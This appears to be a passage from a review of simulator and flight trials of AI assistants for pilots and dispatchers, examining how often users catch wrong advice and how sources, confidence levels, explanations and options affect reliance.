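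Finally, the dispatchers need to see enough good advice before the error to trust the assistant as they would in service. The pilots with the automatic version had seen two reasonable suggestions before the bad one. A dispatcher who has used an assistant for three months may have seen several hundred, and no single session can reproduce that. One solution is to let dispatchers use the assistant on practice flights for a few weeks and plant the error late in that period. The error should appear on different flights for different dispatchers, so that they can't warn each other where to expect it.

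### Reasons to doubt the results

Pilots in an experiment are probably more suspicious than they would be at work, because they know that researchers don't usually bring people in to watch an uneventful flight. Catch rates from experiments may therefore be too high. The students followed almost two thirds of the wrong instructions even though the researchers had warned them about the aid. But mistakes in a simulator hurt nobody, so a student working for course credit has less reason to check a gauge than a captain with 180 passengers. This would make the measured catch rates too low. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, but long sessions in which nearly everything is routine would at least reduce the suspicion.

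The old tools also could not hold a conversation. The route planner drew a route on a map without explaining it, while a language model can explain its recommendation and answer questions. The on-request version is probably the closest match to a chat assistant, since it suggested a route only when the pilot asked. Three of its ten users took the bad route. A pilot with a modern assistant could ask what happens if the forecast is wrong, but most of the pilots who accepted the eastern route did so because they had not thought to ask that. The assistant might raise the question unprompted, which would help. It might equally offer a sensible-sounding reason for the eastern route, as several models did for closing the cowl flap during an engine fire. Only trials with current assistants can show which is more likely, and the 1990s figures should not be used to estimate how often users would catch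 errors from any product now on sale.

Planting one error per person also yields very little data. A result of four pilots out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. A team would need about 32 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 40%, and airline pilots' time is expensive. Giving each person a dozen errors, as Skitka did, produces more data but may make people more alert. A compromise is to hold sessions months apart, plant one error of a different kind in each, and report the results for the first error separately.

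Another weakness of the pilot experiment is that its evidence on bad advice comes from a single flight. Testing 300 pilots would have shown very precisely how people respond to one bad route through the storms over Texas, but not how they respond to other errors. An airline would learn more from testing ten different errors with 30 pilots each.

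## Simulator and flight trials of current AI assistants

Researchers have tested several newer assistants with pilots, mostly in simulators and occasionally in real aircraft. Most of these trials measured whether the assistant reduced workload and whether pilots liked it. In one trial, a language model gave two pilots plausible but wrong advice that the researchers had not planted, and both pilots followed it and crashed.

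### Two take-offs from Telluride

In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues compared two assistants in simulated flights from Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado. They modelled the flights on real accidents. The 23 volunteers included a larger share of private pilots and a smaller share of airline pilots than the US pilot population. The volunteers knew they would be testing one of two systems, but not which one.

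The researchers made the take-off as hard as they could. The aircraft, a single-engine Beech G36, was at its maximum weight, and at 39°C the air was as thin as it would normally be at about 14,000 feet. A ten-knot wind from the east favoured runway 09, but that runway slopes uphill and leads into a canyon. Taking off in the opposite direction, from runway 27, was safer despite the tailwind.

The control group had Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model that could search the aircraft's manuals, runway and airspace information, and YouTube videos about flying technique. Pilots could type or speak their questions. The researchers encouraged them to use the model but did not require it.

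The other group used LISA, which the researchers had built. LISA reads the aircraft's speed, position and engine data from the simulator, compares the situation with reports of past accidents and near-accidents, and issues short warnings on its own. Pilots could not ask it questions. During one flight, LISA warned against using runway 09, reminded the pilot to set the propeller and flaps, and later gave a climb speed.

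In the engine-failure scenario, the engine had lost some power. The pilot could see this only on the tachometer, which showed 2,500 revolutions per minute when it should have shown at least 2,650. To pass, the pilot had to abandon the take-off. Every pilot with the language model took off, lost control and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA passed.

The researchers then told the pilots about the engine failure and reset the simulator for the climb scenario. The engine now worked, and each pilot had two attempts to take off and reach 14,500 feet, high enough to clear the mountains. Four of the 11 pilots with the language model (36%) and all of the pilots with LISA reached that altitude.

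Arnold and colleagues do not give the size of the LISA group. It had at most 12 pilots, and 80% would fit eight out of ten. If it was eight out of ten, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the engine-failure scenario less than once in 4,000 experiments. They also excluded anyone who refused to fly in those conditions. This is an odd choice for a safety study, because refusing was a safe response, and the results would not count it as a benefit if the assistant persuaded a pilot to stay on the ground.

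### How the wrong flap setting got through

Most pilots learn to fly in aircraft that take off better with the flaps slightly extended, but the G36 handbook says to keep them up in the climb scenario's conditions. Extended flaps add drag, and a fully loaded aircraft in hot, thin air has little spare power to overcome it.

Two pilots in the control group asked the language model about the flap setting. It gave them the usual rule for training aircraft, which most of the pilots already believed. The wrong setting made the aircraft climb less well, and both pilots lost control and hit the ground.

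A pilot who asks the model about the flaps presumably has some doubt about them. Without the model, the pilot might have checked the handbook, which all the pilots had on a tablet while planning the flight. Arnold and colleagues say that the model's answer removed the doubt.

They call the answer a hallucination, a word often used for facts a model has made up, but this rule is real and correct for many other aircraft. Asking a colleague might not have exposed the error, since most pilots would have given the same answer.

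The model also had access to the right manual at Telluride, but it still gave the general rule. The models that closed the cowl flap during an engine fire, in tests by Yuan and colleagues, had no handbook, so supplying one might have corrected them. In the Telluride case, the study does not establish whether the search missed the relevant page or the model found it and gave the general rule anyway. A developer would need to know which happened, because better searching would fix only the first fault.

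### How much the crashes prove

The other nine pilots in the control group did not use the language model in the climb scenario. Arnold and colleagues attribute this to frustration and lost trust after the engine failure, and many users also disliked the model's long answers. The 36% success rate therefore mostly measures how pilots performed without help.

Seven of the 11 pilots failed the scenario, so if the two who asked about flaps are among the seven, five of the nine who asked nothing also failed. Two pilots picked at random from the 11 would both have failed 38% of the time. The crashes are a clear example of how a pilot can miss a plausible error, but the numbers are too small to show that asking the model made a crash more likely. The flaps were also only one of several traps, along with the choice of runway and the instinct to pull the nose up when the aircraft stops climbing.

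Two pilots are too few to give a useful estimate of how often pilots catch this kind of error. Neither caught it, but there would be a 25% chance of that even if pilots in general caught half of such errors, and about a 5% chance if they caught 78%.

The difference between the two groups is much too large to be due to chance, but LISA had the advantage of being able to read the instruments and speak up without being asked. The researchers had given the language model only the aircraft and the departure and destination airports, so it had no information about the low engine speed unless the pilot mentioned it, and a pilot who had noticed the low reading would have had little need to ask. The language model might have done much better with live data and permission to interrupt.

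LISA also works from accident reports, and the scenarios came from accident reports. Arnold and colleagues do not mention removing the accidents used in the scenarios from LISA's data. If they were still there, LISA might do less well in a kind of emergency it had no report of.

The study had no group without an assistant. Arnold and colleagues explain that pilots with no AI would have realised they were the control group. This is a fair reason, but it means the study cannot show whether the language model was better or worse than no assistant in the engine-failure scenario.

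The simulator was Microsoft Flight Simulator 2020 with controls made for home use. It gave pilots little sense of motion and no peripheral vision, which probably made it easier for both groups to lose control. The pilots flew an unfamiliar aircraft after ten minutes of practice in a different one. They also flew alone, whereas an airline crew would have had a second person watching the tachometer.

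The language model is more than two years old, and a current one might well give the right flap setting. But the newer models in Yuan and colleagues' tests still gave common practice instead of the handbook procedure in some cases, so a developer should retest this kind of question rather than assume that newer models answer it correctly.

### Diversion advice in an airliner simulator

Two other trials concern where to land when something goes wrong, a decision that airline crews face more often. In *HARVIS*, Bejarano, Rodríguez Vázquez and colleagues (2022) tested an assistant that ranks the airports within reach. The assistant predates current language models and uses a neural network trained on earlier flights to predict the path to each airport. The pilot sees the list on a tablet and can reorder it by criteria such as distance or weather.

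Eight professional pilots used the assistant in an Airbus A320 simulator at ENAC, the French civil aviation university. Each flew alone from Malaga towards Munich twice, once with an engine failure and once with a sick passenger. They took an average of 4 minutes 37 seconds to choose an airport after the engine failure and 3 minutes 37 seconds in the medical emergency. Bejarano and colleagues consider this fast compared with the usual process of collecting information by radio, but nobody flew without the assistant, so the trial has no baseline time for comparison.

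The pilots applied their own criteria rather than simply accepting the ranking. The paper describes six of the eight choices after the engine failure, and of those six, only one was the top-ranked airport. Other pilots wanted a longer runway, a maintenance base or an airport they knew. In the medical emergency, four pilots chose a large airport further away, and one wanted to consult the airline before deciding.

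Disagreeing with a ranking is different from noticing a false fact, so this is weaker evidence of the independent judgment that a safety argument needs than it appears. A pilot who rejects the top airport in favour of one with a longer runway is still relying on the runway lengths in the list. The prototype's list also didn't show which runways were closed or which landing systems were out of service, and Bejarano and colleagues list this as a future improvement. A pilot could therefore have weighed the priorities carefully and still chosen an airport with no usable runway.

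When the researchers asked the eight pilots which airport they would have picked without the assistant, only three could answer. The other five said they would have needed more information from air traffic control or the airline. Pilots who knew the area decided faster and would presumably be the most likely to notice a wrong entry in the assistant's list, but pilots in unfamiliar areas have the most use for it.

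*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more modern version built at Stanford University. The assistant connects OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to an A320neo in the X-Plane flight simulator. When the pilot asks a question or one of the aircraft's main warnings sounds, software collects the flight data, warning messages, weather and nearby runways, then retrieves the ten most relevant passages from the manuals. The model uses this information to write its advice.

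Three professional pilots tried the assistant in two situations. On a flight from Miami to San Francisco, the fuel in the two wings became unbalanced, and the assistant suggested a possible leak and ranked airports for a diversion. On the final approach to Seattle in bad weather, two hydraulic pumps failed, and the assistant advised the pilot to continue the approach and land, because more systems might fail if the plane stayed in the air.

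All three pilots valued the assistant's help with choosing an airport. They asked for voice control, runway directions and NOTAMs. Without NOTAMs, the assistant could recommend a runway that had closed that morning.

Schlichting and colleagues observed that pilots who followed the advice resolved the situation faster than those who did not, but add that speed is not necessarily a measure of success. Near Seattle, another crew might have broken off the approach to work through the checklist and recalculate the landing distance, since weaker braking takes more runway, though continuing could still have been the right decision. The paper describes no independent check of the advice, so the time saved could equally have come from good or bad advice.

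The design solves one of the problems at Telluride, because the model receives live data and can respond before the pilot asks. But it probably would not have alerted the pilot there either, because the failing engine set off no warning, and without a warning the assistant responds only to questions.

### More mistakes with guidance that was mostly right

An assistant can make pilots less accurate even when its advice is correct. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that guides pilots through a checklist before take-off. Sensors on the pilot's forehead measure blood oxygen in the front of the brain, and software uses the readings to estimate whether the pilot's workload is too low, too high or about right. A small language model, Microsoft's Phi-3, then selects the format of the next instruction (text, speech or a virtual hand pointing at the control) and how much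 detail to include.

Eight licensed pilots, only one of them a Black Hawk pilot, worked through nine procedures in a virtual-reality Black Hawk helicopter. Each did the checklist once with a paper checklist alone, once with guidance in a randomly chosen form, and once with guidance that adapted to the pilot, in varying order. All three versions alerted pilots to mistakes.

Pilots said the adaptive system gave them the right amount of information at the right moment. Their working memory was also in the "optimal" range more often, according to the brain measurements. But they made about 55% more errors than with the paper checklist. That difference had about a 2% chance of arising by luck. The random guidance led to about as many errors, so the cause was probably the guidance itself and not the way it adapted.

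The paper's abstract and conclusion also attribute faster completion to the system, but the difference in time was not statistically significant.

Wen and colleagues suspect that the pilots became complacent. The language model only adapted instructions from a fixed script, so bad advice probably doesn't explain most of the extra errors. One pilot complained that with the paper checklist, "I had to constantly check things myself". That checking may be why pilots made fewer errors with the paper version.

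The system in the trial sometimes gave pilots wrong information because its record of the cockpit fell out of step with what they had done. This produced false errors at a rate of about 5%, which Wen and colleagues left out of their error counts. The pilots' reactions to these false alerts would have been at least as interesting as the counts, since a pilot who changes a switch that was already set correctly has acted on a wrong message.

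Eight pilots are too few to support firm conclusions, and running a checklist on the ground is very different from handling an emergency in the air. Still, the trial would have looked like a success if it had measured only workload and satisfaction.

### Larger trials with results still to come

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested the cockpit assistant AIR-DA in a simulator study with a stronger design than the trials at ENAC and Stanford, because all 21 pilots flew each situation with and without the assistant. During taxiing, the assistant followed radio calls with ground control and helped the pilot keep track of clearances. It supported decisions in cruise and later helped prepare the landing. DLR recorded where pilots looked, what they decided about the rest of the flight, their workload and their awareness of the situation, and asked how far they trusted the assistant.

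The study was part of JARVIS, a European research project. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, an article on the European Commission's research database, CORDIS, adds no findings to DLR's account, and both describe the analysis as unfinished. CORDIS now lists a validation report for the project's first "solution", which appears to be AIR-DA. According to CORDIS, the project aimed to bring AIR-DA to level 4 on the nine-level scale for technical maturity, which means that the technology works in a laboratory. Even excellent results would therefore leave it a long way from service.

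The eye-tracking data could be valuable if DLR compares them with the pilots' decisions. If pilots with the assistant looked less often at the original source of a clearance, that would be an early sign of automation bias. But pilots can look at a display without asking the right question about it, as did those who studied the storms over Texas and still chose the poor route.

The largest flight trial took place in California and tested an assistant from the Stanford laboratory that built LeRAAT. Beach reports in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* that 24 students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two specially designed scenarios, one with the assistant and one without. The assistant ran on an iPad and searched manuals and checklists. FlightGlobal reported that the trial aimed to measure the assistant's effect on workload, decisions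 and the diagnosis of ambiguous faults.

The team tested rarer and more dangerous failures on the ground, in a motion simulator. One test pilot said the flights helped him understand what information pilots trusted and what they asked next under pressure. If some of that information was wrong, these observations would show more about plausible errors than a workload score would.

The researchers were still analysing the results in January 2026 and planned a paper, but none seems to have appeared by early December. The paper should report whether the two scenarios were equally difficult and whether half the pilots had the assistant in each. If every pilot used the assistant in the easier scenario, it would look helpful even if it had no effect.

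Beach reports that the team worked extensively to reduce invented answers so that pilots could trust the advice under pressure. That trust could also make pilots less likely to catch the remaining errors. The laboratory's head, Mykel Kochenderfer, said in CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* that his team's experience was promising but that the industry has "a long way to go" in hardening the technology and establishing trust.

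### Short flight trials and strong claims

Other trials have drawn firmer conclusions from less evidence. In May 2025, four test pilots made four flights over north-eastern Italy in a four-seat Pipistrel Panthera with a digital co-pilot from a European project called DARWIN. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* reports that the pilots acted out drowsiness, incapacitation and a passenger's illness. The system could suggest a diversion or start an emergency landing by itself, so it was more than an assistant in the sense used here.

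DLR's project summary page, *DARWIN*, states that the flights confirmed lower workload, better awareness and safe support for flying with fewer pilots, but it gives no figures. Four flights can show that the equipment works in an aircraft and that the pilots can operate it, but not that flying with one pilot would be safe.

DLR has run further simulator studies with similarly general results. DLR (2025) concluded from initial results that a display for working with the DARWIN assistant can support a pilot flying alone. In DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025), 14 airline pilots tried a virtual co-pilot and a co-pilot on the ground, and gave positive feedback on both.

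Beacon AI's flights with Murdock on US Air Force tankers tested whether a portable assistant can take data from an operational aircraft's avionics without changes to its critical systems, which a simulator cannot test. Anews reported that the flights used three airfields over three weeks, starting during a military exercise in Florida. The company's chief executive said that it would expand the system's role as experience and evidence supported it. That plan is sensible, but flight hours alone are not enough evidence to justify a larger role.

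### Which trials tested wrong advice

The table covers the main trials. "Not stated" means that the published accounts do not mention it.

| Trial | Pilots | Wrong advice included? | Catch rate measured? | What researchers measured or set out to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telluride (language model and LISA) | 23 | Yes, by accident, for two pilots | No, but both followed it | Crashes, time to climb, helpfulness ratings |
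| HARVIS at ENAC | 8 | None reported | No | Decision time, airport chosen, workload, usability, trust |
| LeRAAT at Stanford | 3 | None reported | No | Pilots' comments |
| AdaptiveCoPilot | 8 | Yes, by accident, as false error alerts | No | Pilots' own errors, time, brain activity, opinions |
| AIR-DA (JARVIS) | 21 | Not stated | Not stated | Attention, decisions, workload, awareness, trust |
| Stanford and US Air Force | 24 | Not stated | Not stated | Workload, decisions, fault diagnosis |
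| DARWIN flights | 4 | Not stated | Not stated | Robustness, user interface |
| Murdock flights | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Flights and hours |

No published result from these trials includes a catch rate. The two unfinished analyses could still provide one, but neither trial's announced aims included it.

Existing kinds of trials could fill the gap. In the HARVIS simulator, for example, researchers could have listed an airport with a closed runway and put the closure notice on the pilot's tablet. Planting one such error for each of 21 or 24 pilots would give only a rough figure, but it would be the first of its kind for a current cockpit assistant.

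### Why pilots can like an assistant that is wrong

Pilots can rate an assistant lower only for the errors they notice, and a plausible error may even feel like good service. The two pilots at Telluride asked a question and got a prompt answer that agreed with what they had learned. On a cooler day with a lighter aircraft, they would probably have climbed away with the flaps extended and thought well of the assistant.

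In Arnold and colleagues' study, pilots' ratings of the assistant, LISA, also followed their own performance. One inexperienced pilot deliberately ignored LISA's advice, then gave it the lowest possible score and blamed it for not preventing the accidents. A pilot who landed safely after bad advice might have rated it too highly.

Some scores reflect politeness or too little experience with the assistant. Arnold and colleagues asked the few pilots who rated the language model three or four out of five to explain their scores. The pilots said that they had barely used it and felt unable to judge it, or that they had not wanted to offend the researchers.

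All eight pilots at ENAC agreed that the assistant was useful, and seven would have used it in operations, although it could not tell them whether a runway was closed. They were judging the sound idea of having everything in one place, and none of them had the time or the documents to check the list.

Small trials also give pilots few chances to meet an error. In the LeRAAT trial, three pilots each faced two situations, for a total of six encounters with the assistant. If the assistant gave wrong advice one time in ten, and the encounters were independent, there would be a 53% chance of seeing no wrong advice in all six. But the three pilots faced the same two situations, so the assistant had even fewer chances to fail.

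An assistant that discourages pilots from checking its answers against the landing tables will reduce their workload, because checking takes work. Researchers can therefore interpret a lower workload score only if they also record whether the pilot checked and whether the advice was right.

Opinions are still worth collecting for other purposes. Pilots at ENAC said that the list showed too much data and that, unlike a human colleague, the assistant never challenged their reasons. The pilots who tried LeRAAT noticed that NOTAMs were missing. Even an accurate assistant will prevent few accidents if nine out of 11 pilots stop using it.

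## Comparisons of ways to present advice so that errors can be noticed

If pilots' ratings can't show which version of an assistant is safer, researchers have to compare what pilots do with each one. A developer can present the same advice with a source, a confidence level or a list of alternatives, and each addition can change how often the assistant errs, how often users catch its errors, and how often they reject correct advice. Rejecting correct advice can be as deadly as following an error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the warship USS Vincennes, whose combat system correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner in 1988. The crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

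### Recommending an airport, or helping pilots find one

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of helping pilots choose a diversion airport. One version of the tool ranks the nearby airports once an emergency occurs and recommends up to three. Zhang and colleagues expected this to make pilots reason backward, starting from the answer and looking for objections. The other version, continuous support, marks possible problems at each nearby airport in yellow or red throughout the flight, without recommending any airport, so that the pilot can reason forward from the situation and already has a plan when something goes wrong.

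The 32 professional pilots came from four German airlines and had a median of 2,500 flight hours. Each flew alone in an A320 simulator with the tool on a tablet. Eight had recommendations, eight had continuous support, eight had both, and eight had a plain table with the same airport data and no AI. The recommendations came from a hand-tuned scoring formula, not a language model.

Every pilot faced the same three situations. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, the tool's sensible recommendation. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the tool recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected disagreement because four pilots consulted beforehand had preferred to stay in Europe, but 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight without AI.

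The third situation tested whether pilots would notice something the tool had left out. Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing, and the tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternate. But all the other flights to Hamburg had to divert too, so Hanover was filling up. The tool had no traffic data, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the data in the table.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Ruled out Hanover because of traffic |
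|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The difference between the plain table and the recommendations is fairly strong evidence that a recommendation can keep pilots from thinking of something that isn't on the screen. A gap that large, in that direction, would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The evidence that continuous support helps is much weaker. The split of six pilots to three between recommendations alone and both together would occur by chance about 16% of the time, and a split of six to four about 30%.

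The plain table also looks better in the first column than in the second because two of the pilots who used it avoided Hanover for other reasons, such as Berlin being closer, without thinking of the traffic. In the recommendations group, the two pilots who thought of the traffic had both ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options.

Continuous support misled some pilots in a different way. The tool marked the slightly wet runways at Berlin and several other airports in red. Many pilots thought the wetness was harmless but still found the red hard to ignore, which made Hanover look better. An assistant can therefore push a pilot towards a poor choice without recommending anything.

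Recommendations saved less time than the researchers had expected. After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided 85 seconds faster on average than those with the plain table, a statistically borderline difference. Those with continuous support were 99 seconds faster, and those with both 119 seconds faster. In the medical emergency, pilots with both decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone (also borderline), probably because the recommendation confirmed a plan they had already made. After the airport closure, when nobody was in a hurry, decision times did not differ significantly between versions.

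Zhang and colleagues concluded that an assistant should mainly help pilots gather and understand information. They considered recommendations optional and thought any should come late, to confirm or challenge the pilot's own idea. They also found that an interruption can undo the preparation that continuous support gives pilots. The aircraft moved during the several minutes pilots spent securing the failed engine, so they had to reorient themselves.

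*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), a follow-up from the same research group, extends the idea to other decisions, including stock investment. It also reports that continuous hints reduced over-reliance among the pilots, but four pilots against six is not enough evidence for so firm a claim.

A test in emergency medicine suggests that organising the information may not be enough. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 clinicians listened to descriptions of injured children and had 30 seconds after each one to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had no support in some cases, a display summarising the findings in others, and in the rest a display that also gave recommendations, a quarter of them deliberately wrong. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no support.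 The summary alone made no significant difference, but the two displays did not differ significantly from each other.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

One pilot in Zhang and colleagues' study compared the problem to a captain who names a favourite airport and then asks the first officer's opinion. The first officer will probably agree, so a good captain asks for the first officer's view before giving their own. An assistant could do the same by withholding its recommendation until the user has entered a decision.

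The clinicians often decided before the recommendation appeared, and their answers show both the benefit and the cost. In 31 decisions they had the right answer before a wrong recommendation came up, and they switched to the wrong one only twice. But in 66 decisions they had the wrong answer before a correct recommendation came up, and they corrected only 15. Deciding first therefore seems to help people resist errors and also to make them reject correct advice. It does not change how often the assistant errs. (The researchers did not assign anyone to decide early, so part of the pattern may come from the kind of person who does.)

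People who know little about the subject are less protected from wrong advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people recruited online answered difficult questions, saw a language model's advice and answered again. On the logic questions, people who saw ordinary advice switched to a wrong answer 56% of the time when it differed from their own. Training may help, since Kahn and colleagues found that 236 cadets at the US Military Academy trusted an algorithm's advice more appropriately than the general public did. But everyone in both studies decided before seeing the advice, so neither study shows how much deciding first contributed.

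### A link to the source

A link to the exact manual passage makes it quicker to check for errors, but doesn't change the assistant's error rate. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested links with 308 people, who each answered eight factual questions with help from a language model. Half of the model's answers were wrong. The answers came with three web links, an explanation, both or neither.

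| Added to the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% |
| Links | 32% | 27% |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% |
| Links and explanation | 23% | 20% |

Links alone improved both figures, but people still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers. The questions were deliberately hard, so pilots should do better on their own subject. The larger problem is that 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. When people opened a link beside a wrong answer, they got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they did not. Linking to the relevant paragraph might work better than linking to a whole web page, but the experiment did not test this.

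These links led to real pages that were mostly accurate. A real source can still fail to support the claim it is cited for. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that popular AI search tools often make statements their sources do not support. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) examined whether people notice bad references. People who saw references spent more time on the answer and clicked more, but invalid links did not significantly reduce their trust. A reference can therefore make a wrong answer more believable if nobody reads it.

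In the earlier runway example, the link could open a real manual page for the wrong version of the jet. Showing the jet's version and the manual's edition next to the passage would at least make the mismatch visible.

### A stated confidence level

A confidence level could help users decide which answers to check. If it works, they catch more errors among the low-confidence answers and reject fewer correct answers among the rest. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, one group saw the model's less certain words highlighted in red and pink. On the logic questions, this group resisted wrong advice 62% of the time, compared with 44% for people who saw advice without highlighting. But they followed correct advice only 52% of the time, compared with 66%. The second difference could be due to chance, but the highlighting seems to have made people more suspicious of the advice in general.

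Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found something similar when they showed people the AI's probability for each possible answer. In their test with logic questions, they divided 80 people among four versions of the advice, and the AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw the probabilities corrected 35% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answer. But they also agreed with its correct answers less often (55%, compared with 62.5%).

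All this assumes that the assistant is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose it makes 100 errors and reports high confidence on 80 of them. A dispatcher who checks only the low-confidence answers will catch at most 20. In the runway example, an assistant with outdated data would probably report high confidence that the partly closed runway is 2,000 m long, because that is the figure in its data.

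People may also become more confident in their own decisions when the assistant sounds confident. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI reported high certainty. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people changed their answers, but that the quality of the explanation mattered a good deal.

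### An explanation

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. The share of wrong answers they caught fell from 22% to 17%. But when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, people got the question right 30% of the time, compared with 17% when the explanation was consistent. Assistants that write more coherent explanations may therefore remove one of the clues that users rely on to notice errors.

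In a study by Cohen and colleagues, a language model's explanation raised the share of AI errors that people corrected on logic questions from 27.5% to 47.5%, and raised agreement with correct answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. On visual puzzles, people with an explanation corrected only 16.2% of the errors, the lowest figure of any version, though the differences between versions fell just short of statistical significance. One possible reason is that a description of a picture is harder to test than a verbal argument, which a reader can check step by step. If so, an explanation might help a dispatcher more with a rule about alternate airports than with a radar image.

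Another kind of explanation shows what the assistant took into account. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched AI agents manage simulated traffic and could see which aircraft each agent considered relevant. They noticed that one agent treated a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a concern, although the speed difference was only 12 knots. The study did not count how many errors the controllers caught, but it shows how displaying the inputs can expose a bad premise.

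Pilots seem to want this too. Of the 32 pilots in Zhang and colleagues' study, 17 asked exactly what the tool's figures covered, such as whether the fuel remaining at an airport included the final reserve, while only three wondered why it gave a particular recommendation. For the crew with jammed flaps in the runway example, a line reading "Flaps: normal" might be more useful than a paragraph of reasons.

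### Several options

Showing a pilot three routes instead of one means the pilot has to compare them, not just decide whether one is acceptable, and may notice a problem while doing so. This could raise the catch rate, but it doesn't address errors in the data behind the options. In *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, Hentati, Letouze and colleagues had six airline pilots try three versions of a rerouting assistant. One always proposed three routes, another proposed two, and the third proposed a single route for minor threats. Pilots decided quickly with the single route, and the researchers suspected that some accepted it just because it was there. Pilots took longer with more options but found the three-route version the most useful. The trial included no deliberate errors, so it shows that the number of options changed pilots' behaviour, but not whether it changed the catch rate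 or how often they rejected a good route.

Options can also share the same fault. The tool in the Hamburg case offered up to three airports, but it had no traffic data for any of them. If an assistant calculates three landing distances from the wrong table, comparing them will not reveal the mistake. Varying the assumptions would help more, with one route that is best if the forecast holds and another that is best if it doesn't.

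### A second independent system

A second system can block an answer before the user sees it, which lowers the error rate, or display a warning, which may raise the catch rate. In *Improving Decision-Making of Civilian and Military Pilots Under Pressure*, De Morais, Giollo and colleagues used one small language model to answer questions about risky situations and another to score the answers. In three flying decisions, such as whether to turn off the weather radar, the first model always chose the risky option, while all 36 pilots chose the safe one.

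The second model scored answers for confidence, completeness and support in the source text, and a dangerous choice can score high on all three. Because two models may share the same biases, De Morais and colleagues recommend using models from different families, several judges and spot checks by people. They did not report how many errors the second model caught, so the experiment shows the risk but not how much a second model helps.

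Even an independent checker can raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose the assistant is wrong once in 1,000 answers, and the checker flags 90% of the errors but also 2% of the correct answers. On average, it would flag 0.9 errors and about 20 correct answers per 1,000. Users would see about 22 false alarms for every real one, and would either soon learn to dismiss the alarms or reject a lot of good advice.

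### Refusing to answer

An assistant can also refuse questions outside the domain in which its developers tested it. This reduces wrong answers but also withholds some correct ones, which leaves the user about as badly off as if they had received those answers and rejected them.

The closest evidence on refusals is a calculation by Cohen and colleagues, not a trial. They took people's answers to visual puzzles, given with the AI's probabilities on display, and replaced them with the AI's answers only where the AI's first choice was much more probable than its second. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5%, but the share of the AI's errors that people corrected fell from 37.5% to 31.2%, because the AI sometimes gave a wrong answer by a wide margin and the rule let those errors through. An assistant that refuses only when its confidence is low would also let through its confident errors.

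Fixed conditions for refusing to answer would be more dependable. For example, the assistant could refuse to assess a runway if its NOTAM data are more than an hour old or if nobody has entered the aircraft version. But these conditions would not have stopped the wrong flap advice at Telluride, because the question was ordinary and the model had access to the right manual. Users may also assume that the assistant can answer well any question it doesn't refuse.

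### How much time there is to check

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened a source took 2.1 minutes per question on average, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who saw links but did not open them. A dispatcher usually has time for a two-minute check before departure, but checking four recommendations for each of 15 flights in a shift would take two hours. It makes more sense to require the check only for advice that could endanger the flight, such as the choice of alternate.

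A crew dealing with a fire does not have two minutes for each answer. In Zhang and colleagues' study of a medical emergency, many pilots considered only the first airport on the list, so a longer list would have made little difference to them. In a third of their decisions, the clinicians moved on before the recommendation appeared. Asking people to decide before they see the advice could also slow them down. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* cites an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the advice before making their own decision.

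Most of the checking for emergencies has to happen earlier. The airline can approve each checklist in advance and allow the assistant only to display it word for word. Pilots can use continuous support in cruise to prepare a diversion plan, and a dispatcher can check the landing data while the crew deals with the fire. Short spoken warnings like LISA's take little time to hear, but the crew still can't check them, so their accuracy matters even more.

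### Testing a remedy

To test a remedy, a team should give two similar groups of pilots or dispatchers the same advice, with the same planted errors, and add the remedy for only one group. Both groups also need plenty of correct advice, so that the team can count how much of it each group rejects. If the remedy acts before the user sees anything, as a refusal rule or second system does, the team should instead put the same questions to the assistant with the remedy on and off, and count how many wrong and correct answers it blocks.

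In a similar test, described in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people six layouts of a language model's reasoning, with errors planted in some examples and not in others. The most popular layout, a plan followed by its execution, got 26% of the votes. With it, people located 57% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19% of the correct examples. With plain step-by-step reasoning, which got 22% of the votes, they located 95% of the errors and raised false alarms on 8% of the correct examples. The exact figures are uncertain with so few people, but a developer who chose the most popular layout would have picked one much worse for catching errors.

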